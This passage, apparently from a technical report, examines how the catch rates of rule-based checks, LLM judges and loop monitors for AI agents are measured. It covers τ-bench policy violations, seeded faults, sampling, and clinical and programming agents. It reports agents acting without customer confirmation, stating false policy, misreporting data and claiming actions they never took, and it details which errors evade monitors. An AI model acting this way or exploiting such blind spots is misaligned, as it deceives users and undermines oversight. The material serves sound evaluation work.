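Checking only the end state prevents many false alarms about the steps an agent took, but it misses every error that leaves the records correct. *CXBench* (2026) notes τ-bench's own warning that a correct outcome may violate policy, for example when an agent processes a return without explicit confirmation.

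Cao and colleagues, whose tests found violations in 27% to 78% of successes, ran each agent four times through τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. They took τ-bench's own verdict on whether each run succeeded, which rests largely on the final state of the database, and then applied six further tests:

- The agent's actions comply with the policy.
- Its statements about the policy match the policy's text.
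- The actions it claims match the calls it made.
- The data it reports match the tool results.
- It respects the customer's stated wishes.
- It answers the customer's direct questions, or explains why it can't.

Each test scores 0 or 1. They multiply τ-bench's verdict by all six scores, so a single failure turns a success into a failure.

| Agent's model and domain | Success rate on τ-bench | Success rate after the six tests | Share of successes with a violation |
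|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The choice of check changes which agent looks better. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking on τ-bench's own score but falls well behind it after the six tests.

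A check of the end state can miss a policy violation, as one airline run shows. The customer asked to use a travel certificate when changing his flight. When the system rejected the certificate, the agent switched to his gift card without asking him, although the policy requires explicit confirmation. The benchmark's expected solution also used the gift card, so the final database matched and the run received full marks. A rule requiring a new confirmation after a failed payment could have detected the switch from the trace.

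The shares in the table depend on an LLM judge, GPT-5, which read the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript of each run. One of the three agents it graded was also built on GPT-5. The researchers reviewed the flagged airline runs and also checked a random sample of 150 of GPT-5's verdicts by hand, agreeing with 89%. For unnecessary and forbidden actions, they used an automatic comparison, which found that the agent had taken an action not in the expected solution in about 90% of the cases GPT-5 had flagged. This only partly supports GPT-5's verdicts, because the comparison can show that an action was unexpected but not that it was wrong. It would also have counted the $186 booking as an extra action.

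The violations also include more than broken procedures. In the airline runs, actions that broke the policy made up 24% to 35% of violations, depending on the model, false statements about the policy 26% to 48%, and wrongly reported data 5% to 28%. The last two tests, on the customer's wishes and questions, contributed at most 11%, so the totals would change little without them. A check of the database misses all of these violations. Rules applied to the trace could catch some, particularly missing steps and figures that contradict a tool result, but false statements about the policy are free text and raise the same difficulty as the courier example.

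*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found an even higher share on τ²-bench. Of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. Some violations were minor. In 11 instances, the agent did a sum in its reply instead of using the calculator its instructions required, as in "$248 + $259 = $507", which is correct. Cao and colleagues' tests don't account for severity either, so a run with one careless sentence about baggage counts the same as one in which the agent charged the wrong card.

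## How is a detector's catch rate measured?

A rule's condition determines which errors it can detect, but the share it catches also depends on which errors the agent makes, so measuring that share requires counting errors. The two main methods are labeling real runs, including some that the detector passed, and putting known errors into correct runs to see how many the detector flags.

### Labelling real runs

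In the refund example, reviewing all 395 flagged runs shows that 300 are wrong but reveals none of the misses. Reading the 9,605 unflagged runs as well would take about 800 hours at five minutes each, so staff read a random sample of 500. Suppose they find 10 wrong runs:

```
share of unflagged runs that are wrong    10 / 500        = 2%
estimated misses                          0.02 × 9,605    ≈ 192
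estimated wrong runs in total             300 + 192       = 492
estimated catch rate                      300 / 492       ≈ 61%
```

The example has 200 misses and a true catch rate of 60%, so the estimate from this sample is close, but another sample of 500 could easily contain six wrong runs or 15. With 10 wrong runs in 500, the 95% interval for the share of unflagged runs that are wrong is about 1.0% to 3.6%. That corresponds to between 92 and 350 misses, and a catch rate of roughly 46% to 76%.

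The interval is wide because it is based on only 10 errors. If staff read 2,000 unflagged runs and found 40 wrong ones, the interval would narrow to about 54% to 69%, but the reading would take 167 hours instead of 42. Even if staff found no errors in 500 unflagged runs, the rule could still have missed about 70, which would mean a catch rate of 81%.

Researchers who evaluate document searches have the same problem, because they can't read every document that a search leaves out. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) draws one random sample from the documents that the search returned and another from those it didn't, and estimates the catch rate from both. The estimate is slightly biased because its denominator is also estimated from samples. In the refund example, the estimate would be about one percentage point too high on average, which matters little when the interval is 30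 points wide.

The sample of unflagged runs has to be random. If staff pick runs that led to complaints or look odd, they will find a higher share of errors than the unflagged runs contain overall, and will overestimate how many errors the detector misses. They can still check more of the suspicious runs if they record how they chose them. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this for online platforms that must report how much forbidden content they catch. A classifier sorts the items into groups, people label a random sample from each group, and each group's result is weighted by the group's size.

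Suppose a classifier sorts the 9,605 unflagged refund runs into 1,605 that look suspicious and 8,000 that don't. Staff read 250 from each group and find 25 wrong runs in the first and one in the second. The first group then holds about 160 misses (10% of 1,605) and the second about 32 (0.4% of 8,000), which again makes 192. Treating the 500 runs as one random sample would overstate the misses, because 26 errors in 500 would imply almost 500 misses and a catch rate of 38%. With a classifier this good, the estimate is about as precise as one from 850 runs drawn at random. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but still unbiased, because people decide which runs are wrong. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) treats the same problem for classifiers in production and compares sampling designs by their mean squared error.

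*MCPHunt* (2026) applies this kind of sampling to agents. It tests whether agents carry sensitive data from one connected service to another, using a detector that finds only exact copies of the data. The detector flagged nothing in 698 runs where an agent with no added defence had read sensitive data. An LLM judge read a random 150 of these runs and flagged 12, or 8%, with an interval of 4.6% to 13.5%. The paper does not call this a miss rate, because the labels come from a single judge and the interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the judge's mistakes.

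### Seeding faults into correct runs

Software engineers have deliberately inserted defects to test their tests for about half a century, a technique called mutation testing. Mohammadi tested detectors the same way on his simulated support desk. A script first handles each request correctly. The requests cover six situations. Two call for a refund, either in full or minus a restocking fee. The agent must escalate the other four, because the refund window has closed, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the customer has already been refunded.

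A program seeds a fault by changing one thing in the script's list of tool calls and replaying the list in a fresh copy of the support desk, so the tool results come from the simulated systems. For example, if the program inserts a made-up product code, the lookup fails as it would for an agent that invented one. This produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six fault types, and Mohammadi added 100 correct ones. He knew the right label for all 400 without anyone reading them.

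He ran his eight-rule checker and several LLM judges on the 400 runs. The table shows results for the rules and two of the judges, both built on Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model. The reply-only judge received the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The step-checking judge received the whole trace and was told to check every step against the procedure.

| Seeded fault | Effect on the reply | Eight rules | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
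|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | None | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | None | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | None | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | None | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Becomes a holding message | 100% | 100% | 96% |
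| Adds an invented promise | Gains a false sentence | 0% | 50% | 18% |
| **All 300 faults** | | **67%** | **61%** | **86%** |
| **False alarms on 100 correct runs** | | **0%** | **33%** | **0%** |

The rules caught every fault of four types, but they missed every fault of the other two because no rule required the policy lookup or checked the reply. They caught all 125 faults that made the refund or escalation wrong, but only 43% of the 175 that left it correct.

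### Comparing each fault with its clean parent

Most of the reply-only judge's catches were spurious, although its overall catch rate of 61% was close to the rules' 67%. Four of the six fault types leave the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same text for the faulty run as for its clean parent, the correct run from which the faulty one was made, and could not tell them apart. Its catch rates on these four types still ranged from 34% to 76%.

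The judge got these rates by flagging correct runs too. It flagged 13 of the 17 correct full refunds, 10 of the 17 correct refunds with a restocking fee, and 10 of the 16 correct escalations of orders already refunded. It flagged none of the other 50 correct runs. Skipped eligibility checks and excessive refunds have the highest apparent catch rates because they occur only in cases where a refund is due, and the judge flagged correct runs most often in those cases.

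Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flags on the clean parents:

paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on their clean parents

The reply-only judge scores zero on the four types that leave the reply unchanged. It flagged all 50 early stops but also 17 of their 50 parents, a difference of 66 percentage points. For invented promises, it flagged 25 faulty runs and 17 parents, a difference of 16 points. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses the same measure for agents that work with patient records.

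If the judge's average false-alarm rate of 33% were simply subtracted, the judge would still appear to detect 41% of skipped eligibility checks. Pairing removes this error because each fault and its parent involve the same customer, order and situation.

Catch rates without this comparison can also change for reasons unrelated to detection. In October 2026, Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Catch rates on the four types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. Paired discrimination was zero both times, so the judge had become less likely to flag any output, not worse at finding these faults.

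The extreme case is the judge that flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which was built on the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B. Its catch rate was 99%, but its paired discrimination was about −1 point. Its F1 score, a common measure that combines catch rate and precision, was also high at 0.85, but flagging every run would give an F1 of 0.86 in a test set where three quarters of the runs are faulty.

The step-checking judge did much better, flagging all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the correct runs, for a paired discrimination of 100 points. Mohammadi tested every combination of information and instruction to find out which caused the improvement. A judge that received all the steps scored 69 points on these faults when told to assess only the reply, and 100 when told to check each step. Without the steps, neither instruction helped.

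The step-checking judge still missed most invented promises. It caught all eight runs that promised a voucher but only one of the 42 with another invented sentence. When an agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the trace, the judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, the judge's rationale mentioned the invented content and accepted it. Taking a majority vote of three samples from the judge didn't help and tripled the time per run from about 10 seconds to 30. The vote missed 42 promises, and for 32 of them none of the three samples had flagged the run. These results come from four invented sentences and one small model, so they are a reason to test whether a judge checks the agent's reply, not an estimate of how often judges in general fail to.

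The judge's false-alarm rate is also uncertain. It raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but the 95% interval for its true rate extends up to 3.6%. A judge with that rate would still have a 2.5% chance of raising none in 100 runs. For the refund agent, with 9,500 correct runs a month, a 3.6% rate would mean about 340 false alarms alongside some 430 correct flags. The judge's precision could therefore be anywhere from 55% to 100%. Bringing the upper limit down to 1% would take about 370 correct runs without a false alarm. Correct runs are easy to produce in a simulation, so there is little reason to include only 100 in a test set.

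### Do seeded faults stand for real ones?

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied this question for ordinary programs in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They collected 357 real faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs. They also generated 230,000 mutants, which are copies of a program with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a different comparison operator. For each real fault, they compared a set of tests with the same set plus one test that exposes the fault. If mutants resemble real faults, the larger set should also detect more mutants.

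It did for 73% of the real faults. Of the 95 others, 32 would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutation. For the remaining 63, the researchers found no suitable kind, mostly because the developer had used the wrong algorithm, which had to be modified or rewritten. Small edits to correct code don't produce that sort of mistake. An agent that misunderstands a policy from the start and consistently follows that misunderstanding is probably also hard to imitate by changing one step.

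In a second experiment with automatically generated tests, Just and colleagues found that test sets which detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even when they compared the sets only on code that both had executed. They concluded that mutants are a reasonable substitute for real faults when comparing test sets. This gives some support to using seeded faults to rank detectors, but a detector that catches 86% of seeded faults may catch a different share of real ones. The study used only real faults that developers had noticed and could reproduce, so it can't show whether mutants resemble errors that nobody finds.

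The measured catch rate also depends on how the faults are made. Andrews (2005) concluded that generated mutants were similar to real faults, but that faults seeded by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Just and colleagues point out that only one of the eight programs in that work contained real faults, and that other researchers found a weak correlation when they repeated the work on that program with a different mutation tool. An engineer could therefore underestimate a detector's catch rate by writing deliberately subtle faults for an agent, or overestimate it by writing obvious ones.

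The mix of faults can change the measured catch rate even if every fault is realistic. Mohammadi used equal numbers of six types, and the rules scored 67% because they caught four of the six. If half of an agent's real errors were invented promises and each of the other five types made up a tenth, the same catch rates per type would give the rules 40% instead of 67%, and the step-checking judge 59% instead of 86%. A team can make this correction for its own agent, but it needs labelled real runs to learn the mix.

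Mohammadi's support desk provides a small test of how well seeded faults represent an agent's errors. In the 60 runs where a language model, Qwen2.5 14B, drove the agent, the rules or a check of the outcome found 13 failures. All 13 were early stops. None of the other five seeded types appeared, although his labels would have missed two of those types. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13 failures, compared with 44 of the 50 seeded early stops (88%) in the same session. The 95% interval for 6 out of 13 is wide, from 19% to 75%, but it is entirely below 88%.

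The gap probably exists because the seven missed failures differ from the seeded ones. The seeding program always places an early stop after the eligibility check and ends the run with "I am looking into this and will get back to you." In the seven missed runs, the agent stopped after looking up the order and wrote a reply that read like a resolution.

The advantage of the step-checking judge disappeared as well. In the October tests on seeded faults, its paired discrimination was 84 points, against 15 for the reply-only judge. In the 60 agent-driven runs, the reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 failures and 18 of the 47 runs that passed, a difference of 46 percentage points. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the failures and 4 of the passing runs, a difference of 38 points. This is too little evidence to say that the reply-only judge is better on real failures, particularly since the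 same model drove the agent and judged it. But it means that even a large lead on seeded faults may not carry over to real failures.

Seeded faults can also contain clues that real errors wouldn't. In 75 of Mohammadi's seeded faults, the agent refunds the full price while the reply still states the lower, authorised amount. The model-driven agent stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. A mismatch between the refund and the reply could make a seeded fault easier to find, although the step-checking judge also flagged all 25 skipped checks that had no such mismatch.

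Replaying real incidents avoids some of these problems. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) test agents that diagnose faults in data pipelines. They insert 21 kinds of fault, but also collect real faults from public code repositories. They keep a real fault only if it appears in the version before the fix and is gone in the version after. A refund team could do something similar by saving each confirmed error with a corrected run. These errors would be more realistic than inserted ones, but would include only those that someone had already found.

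### When the labels are wrong

Both methods need correct labels. Seeding provides them automatically, as long as the runs were correct before the errors were added. With real runs, someone has to judge whether each one is wrong, which can be difficult.

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, had agents solve arithmetic word problems with a calculator that gave a wrong result 15% of the time. One of their detectors reports whether the agent checked a result by running the calculation again, which it detects by looking for a repeated call with the same expression. One of the researchers judged 81 traces and agreed with the detector on 67 of them (83%), but the full counts are less reassuring than that percentage.

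| | Reviewer: agent checked | Reviewer: agent didn't check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: agent checked | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Detector: agent didn't check | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

The detector was right in only 4 of the 16 cases where it reported a check. In the other 12, it had mistaken some other repetition, such as a model stuck in a loop, for a check. Agreement was high because the reviewer found no check in 75 of the 81 traces, and the detector usually reported none either. A detector that never reported a check would have agreed with the reviewer on 93% of the traces.

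Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Both would say "checked" in 16/81 × 6/81 = 1.5% of cases and "didn't check" in 65/81 × 75/81 = 74.3%, so they would agree in 75.8% of cases by chance. Kappa is therefore (82.7 − 75.8) / (100 − 75.8), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The detector that never reported a check would score 0.

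Wrong outputs are usually rare too, so a detector can agree with human labels most of the time and still be of little use. But kappa depends on how rare wrong outputs are. The refund rule, with its 60% catch rate and 1% false-alarm rate, has a kappa of 0.66 when 5% of runs are wrong and 0.46 when 1% are. The four counts are more informative than either agreement or kappa, because you can calculate both the catch rate and the precision from them.

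The 83% may even be too high, because the reviewer chose which traces to read and could see the detector's verdict while labelling them. Adeniji and colleagues asked two other people to label 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing any existing labels. Their kappas with the detector on whether the agent had checked its work were 0.28 and −0.18, and their kappa with each other was only 0.29. Because the two labellers agreed so little with each other, much of the disagreement with the detector may come from the question itself. Both agreed with the detector on all 40 traces about whether the final answer was correct, which only required comparing two numbers.

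A catch rate can vary greatly between labellers. Another detector in the study looks for "quiet replacements", where an agent discards a wrong calculator result and continues with the right value, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. The researchers drew 30 events from the 1,020 that the detector had flagged and 30 from 2,148 that it hadn't, and hid the flags from the two labellers. Among the events that could be decided, the first labeller confirmed 20 of 23 flagged events and found 10 misses in 24 unflagged ones. Applying those proportions to all the flagged and unflagged events gives about 887 correct flags and 895 misses, or a catch rate of 50%. The second labeller's answers gave 71%.

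Most of the detector misses counted by the first labeller came from a disagreement over the definition. In eight of the 10, the agent had repeated the calculation, which the detector's definition excludes and the second labeller did not count. Without those eight, the detector's catch rate based on the first labeller's labels rises from 50% to 83%.

Mistakes in reviewing unflagged runs distort the estimated catch rate more when a team samples only a small share of them. In the refund example, each of the 500 sampled runs represents about 19 unflagged runs. If staff wrongly mark 1% of the correct ones as errors, they will report about 15 wrong runs instead of 10. The estimated number of misses then rises from 192 to 288, and the catch rate falls from 61% to 51%. If they instead overlook two of the 10 real errors, the catch rate rises to 66%. The 46% to 76% interval doesn't account for either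 kind of mistake, and both will also distort any correction of the agent's error rate that uses the catch rate.

A second person should therefore read every unflagged run that the first marked as wrong, and some of those marked as correct. For the refund sample, rereading the 10 reported errors would take less than an hour. Shuffling flagged and unflagged runs together and hiding the flags prevents the labellers from following the detector. Adeniji and colleagues did this with the quiet replacements.

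## What share of wrong outputs do rules catch when someone measures it?

Mohammadi's eight rules caught 67% of the faults he seeded, catching every fault of four types and none of the other two. Other tests of rule-based checks show a similar pattern. The catch rate depends mainly on what share of the test's errors someone had already written a rule for, so measured rates range from under half of all errors to nearly all.

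### Checking an agent that orders drugs and tests

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), Neda Ghafouri tested detectors on agents that read electronic health records and order drugs, tests and referrals. The tasks come from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks that physicians wrote for a simulated record system with 100 de-identified patients. Only three of the tasks required a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 about replacing magnesium or potassium. The simulated system acknowledges orders without saving them, so the detectors assessed what the agent tried to order.

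Two agents, built on the open models gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, attempted every task twice, producing 1,260 runs. Ghafouri selected 137 correct runs from these, added 56 scripted ones, and made 416 copies with one seeded fault each. When a fault changed a value that the final answer mentioned, such as a dose, Ghafouri changed the answer to match.

The rule-based checker reads the steps of the run and verifies the patient's identity, the laboratory checks that an order requires, the dose, the values the agent reports, and whether the orders the agent claims to have submitted match those it did submit. The benchmark's grader also uses rules, but it compares answers with reference answers and tests only the orders the agent submitted. The third detector is a panel of six LLM judges, which flags a run if most of the judges do.

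| Seeded fault | Number | Rule checker | Benchmark's grader | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses another patient's record number | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Makes a dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeps the number but changes its unit | 60 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Ignores a laboratory result when deciding on an order | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skips the laboratory check before an order | 38 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
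| Reports a value that contradicts the record | 60 | 70% | 100% | 35% |
| Claims an order that it never submitted | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Uses the wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| **All faults** | **416** | **71%** | **91%** | **87%** |

The checker caught every skipped laboratory check and no wrong codes, while the grader did the reverse. Skipping a check does not change the grader's input, and none of the conditions Ghafouri lists for the checker involves codes.

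The grader's 91% is the highest figure in the table, but a hospital couldn't use the grader on live requests because it needs the right answer in advance. The checker can run without the right answer. Of the 120 faults it missed, 60 were wrong codes and 42 were changed units. If a hospital could add a rule that checked every code against the test, drug or referral the case called for, the checker's catch rate on the same faults would rise from 71% to 86%.

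Combining the checker with the panel of judges raised the catch rate to 97% (95% interval, 95% to 98%). The combination missed about a dozen faults. The judges caught every wrong code and every changed unit, so the missed faults must all be among the 18 misreported values that the checker missed, where the agent read one value in the record and reported another. Misreported values are also the hardest type for the judges, so adding more judges of the same kind would probably help little.

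Ghafouri also assigned each fault a level of potential harm, using fixed rules that no clinician reviewed. Twelve faults fell in the highest level: nine wrong doses, two ignored laboratory results and one wrong code. The checker caught 11 and missed the wrong code. A team could reasonably prefer this checker to one that catches more errors overall but misses some wrong doses. But twelve cases are too few to rank detectors, and most are of a type that the checker never missed.

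### Why the study can't give the checker's false-alarm rate

Ghafouri used only correct runs that both the checker and the grader had already passed, so neither could raise a false alarm on them, and the study has no false-alarm rate to set beside the 71% and the 91%. The checker and the grader also passed all 60 harmless edits in the study, such as reordered fields or an extra zero after a decimal point. This shows that trivial changes don't trigger the rules, but not whether the rules would flag a correct run that takes an unusual route.

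The judges had no part in choosing the correct runs, so those runs can be used to measure their false alarms. The panel's catch rate was 87% and its paired discrimination was about 85 points, which suggests that it flagged around 2% of the correct runs. The combination that caught 97% would have the panel's false alarms plus any from the checker.

The grader accepted 587 of the original 1,260 runs, before any seeding, and the checker flagged nine of these, or 1.5%. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had not retrieved the laboratory result that would have justified the decision. These flags are false alarms if the procedure does not require the lookup when no order follows. Even if all nine were false alarms, the false-alarm rate on accepted runs would be low.

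The same runs allow a rough estimate of how many of the agents' own failures the checker catches. Ghafouri does not calculate it, but the necessary counts are in the study:

```
runs that the grader rejected                1,260 − 587    = 673
runs that the checker flagged                25% of 1,260   ≈ 315
  of which the grader had accepted                              9
rejected runs that the checker flagged       315 − 9        ≈ 306
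share of rejected runs flagged               306 / 673      ≈ 45%
```

The checker caught 71% of the seeded faults but flagged only about 45% of the runs that the grader rejected. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the grader's labels are unreliable. It accepts every run that skips a laboratory check and may reject some correct answers. If a tenth of its rejections were mistaken and the checker had flagged none of those, the checker would have caught about 50% of the correctly rejected runs, still far below 71%.

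A lower catch rate on the agents' own failures is to be expected, because the same person wrote the rules and seeded the faults, and the two lists overlap. The checker verifies doses and patient identity, and the faults include wrong doses and wrong patients. The agents' own mistakes don't follow either list. For example, if an agent is asked for a patient's average glucose level over a day and leaves out one reading, it has probably read the right record and broken none of the checker's rules.

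### Recomputing the agent's totals

Dubey tested rules on mistakes that agents made on their own, with none planted. The agents ran on small open models and carried out generated tasks that end with a stated total. The data behind each task determine the correct answer, so every run can be labeled right or wrong. The rules use only what the agent received, not those data.

The main check recomputes the stated total. A second check confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. Dubey wrote both after inspecting failures in one set of runs, so the checks are bound to look better on that set than on new runs. Dubey then stopped changing the checks and collected another 120 runs on new tasks.

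| Runs | Failures caught by recomputing the total | With the required-call check added | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runs Dubey inspected when writing the checks | 60% | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Runs at a setting that makes the model's output more random | 65% | 96% | 0 of 38 |
| New tasks, with the checks frozen | 54% | 93% | 0 of 64 |

Of the 120 runs on the new tasks, 64 were correct and 56 failed. The checks caught about 52 of the failures, or 93%. That is still good, and the drop from 96% could be chance, since the 95% interval is roughly 83% to 97%. The checks also raised no false alarms on the 64 correct runs, which is encouraging, though the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 5.6%.

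On the runs that Dubey inspected, a statistical monitor that learns what healthy runs look like caught almost as many failures as the recomputation rule (54% against 60%). But the monitor also flagged 11 of the 63 correct runs, so the rule's main advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms.

The required-call check accounts for about 22 of the 52 failures caught on the new tasks. It needs a list of the calls each task requires, which is easy to write for generated tasks of a known form and harder for a support agent whose customers may ask three questions in one message. A team that can't write this list would probably have a catch rate closer to the 54%, even if its agent fails in the same ways as Dubey's.

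Agents in other businesses are unlikely to fail in the same ways. On the new tasks, at least 36 of the 56 failures were arithmetic errors, and the checks caught all 36. They caught only four of the eight failures in which the agent made something up. With so few cases, the true catch rate for invented content could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. If an agent got its arithmetic right but sometimes invented a policy, these checks would catch a much smaller share of its failures.

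Only nine of 175 unprovoked runs contained invented content, and only two of those contained a fabricated input, the type that the grounding check targets. Dubey had decided beforehand to make no claim about detection with fewer than ten cases, and so had to provoke the agents into inventing figures. Recomputing the total caught all 26 resulting failures. The grounding check caught 6 of the 11 it was designed to catch. Neither check raised a false alarm, but only nine of the provoked runs were correct, which is too few to give a good estimate of the false alarm rate.

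Two other checks from the study were reliable but missed most kinds of error. In a set of 30 runs, the five-line completion check caught all seven that ended without an answer. It could not have caught the other four failures, in which the agent replied with invented or muddled content. The check on the form of tool results flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of the runs with seeded corruption in the tool results and 44% of those with seeded loops, but none of the other seeded types. Of its 218 flags, 215 came within one step of the fault, so it is useful for stopping an agent before it acts on bad data, though it missed more than half of the runs with corrupted results.

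### When a rule fires on a run that fails

Programming agents are harder to check this way because there is usually no figure to recompute. Rules for them tend to look for signs of trouble in their behaviour, such as repeating a command or spending too long on one phase.

In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor of this kind called LivePlan. It sorts an agent's actions into phases of a normal workflow, and its rules fire if the agent stalls or loops. A language model then writes advice for the agent. They ran it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from open-source Python projects, each with tests that check whether the agent's change solved the issue. The agent failed to solve 152 of the issues, and the rules never fired in 35 of those failures (23%).

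The other 77% is an upper limit on the share of these failures that the rules detected, because a rule can fire during a failed run without detecting the error that made it fail. For example, a rule might fire early because the agent has run the same search five times, and the agent might then move on and fail an hour later because it has misunderstood the bug.

Wang and colleagues also do not report how often the rules fired on the 148 tasks that the agent solved. If the rules fired on 77% of those as well, a flag would not help predict whether a run will fail. In a separate experiment with another model, LivePlan called its advice-writing model an average of 2.2 times per task. It calls that model only when a rule fires, so the rules evidently fired often.

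The 152 failures also occurred with the monitor switched on. Any runs rescued by LivePlan's advice after it detected a problem are among the 148 successes, not the failures. There may have been few rescues. In a related experiment, the same agent failed 155 tasks without a monitor. If both experiments used the same underlying model, which seems likely but which the researchers do not state, the monitor reduced the number of failures by three.

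Two experts read the 35 failures in which no rule had fired. In some, the agent had changed the wrong part of the code. In others, it had found the right part but written a faulty fix, or had fixed only part of the problem. In all three cases, the sequence of actions can look normal. For example, an agent that edits the wrong function still searches, reads, edits and submits in the usual order, so a rule that checks only the order of actions doesn't fire.

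### A 95.5% catch rate that means very little

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Automata from Agent Traces* for a monitor based on similar signs. They build a map of an agent's behaviour from recorded runs, with one state for each kind of action and a link wherever one action followed another. The monitor follows a new run on this map. Its rules use how often the agent goes in cycles and how many different states it has visited, and the monitor also fires if the agent stays in one state for five or more steps.

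On runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent, the monitor had a catch rate of 95.5% and a precision of 85.9%. It reached its verdict after 32% of the run on average, early enough to stop a failing agent and save most of its cost. But its precision was barely better than chance, because 84.3% of the runs failed and a monitor that flagged runs at random would be right about that often.

Cho and colleagues include a measure that makes this visible:

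lift = precision / error rate

The monitor's lift is 1.02, because 85.9% of the runs it flags are wrong, compared with 84.3% of all runs. A lift of 1 means that a flagged run is no more likely to be wrong than any other run. The paper also points out that flagging every run would give a higher F1 score than the monitor does, 0.914 against 0.904.

The catch rate, precision and error rate together determine how many correct runs the monitor flags. In 1,000 runs with these rates, the numbers would be:

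| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run fails | 805 | 38 | 843 |
| Run succeeds | 132 | 25 | 157 |
| Total | 937 | 63 | 1,000 |

The monitor flags 94% of all runs, including 84% of the successful ones. If it stopped every run it flagged, the agent would complete only 25 of its 157 successful runs. A pass is not good evidence of success either, since 38 of the 63 runs that the monitor passes are failures.

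The same arithmetic works for the other three datasets on which Cho and colleagues tested the monitor. In this table, the error rates and the shares of successes flagged are calculated from the precision, catch rate and lift they report.

| Dataset | Error rate | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (programming) | 84% | 95.5% | 84% | 1.02 |
| τ²-bench (airline service) | 60% | 79.2% | 37% | 1.27 |
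| τ²-bench (retail service) | 33% | 60.0% | 65% | 0.95 |
| SWE-smith (programming) | 16% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Only the airline result suggests that the monitor can tell failures from successes. On the retail tasks, it flagged successes slightly more often than failures, and on SWE-smith, a synthetic dataset, it flagged essentially every run. Cho and colleagues attribute both poor results to maps too coarse to separate the kinds of failure, and say such cases need rules tuned to each dataset.

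The monitor's signal has some value, though. Cho and colleagues also tried several thresholds on a SWE-agent version that uses only the rate of cycling.

| Threshold for the rate of cycling | Failures flagged | Precision | Successes flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | 72% |
| 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | 37% |
| 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | 10% |
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 0% |

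At a threshold of 0.917, the rule caught well under half of the failures but flagged only a tenth of the successes, which makes it far more useful than the detector with the 95.5% catch rate. A team that wanted to restart stuck agents automatically might choose the strictest threshold, which caught about one failure in nine without interrupting any run that would have succeeded.

A rule about loops doesn't seem able to do much better on this agent. Cho and colleagues sorted its failures by behaviour. In 44% of them, the agent was stuck in a cycle of edits and ran for about 99 steps. In the other 56%, it took about 29 steps and nearly always submitted a wrong solution. These shorter runs resemble the 35 that LivePlan's rules missed. Looping also doesn't prove failure, since SWE-agent returned to an earlier state 25 times on average in successful runs and 55 times in failed ones. For agents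 that browse websites, successful runs contained more loops than failed ones.

### A vendor's claim of no false alarms

Vendors of monitoring tools also publish catch rates. *Why Heuristic Detectors Beat LLMs at Finding Agent Failures* (2026) describes 20 rule-based detectors from Pisama, a product built by Nikulainen's team. The detectors look for signs such as repeated tool calls, names and dates from the request that never appear in the output, and claims of a web search when the search tool had returned an error. On a public benchmark, they reportedly reached 60.1% "joint accuracy" with no false positives in 481 detections, while the best language model reached 11.9%.

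The benchmark is *TRAIL* (2025), a set of 148 traces from research and programming tasks with errors labelled inside each trace. According to Nikulainen, it has 841 labelled errors, or between five and six per trace on average. A detector tested on TRAIL has to find particular errors within runs that mostly contain several, rather than decide which of 10,000 refund runs went wrong, so its score isn't a catch rate for wrong runs. A detector that found one error in every trace would flag every run but find only 148 of the 841 errors.

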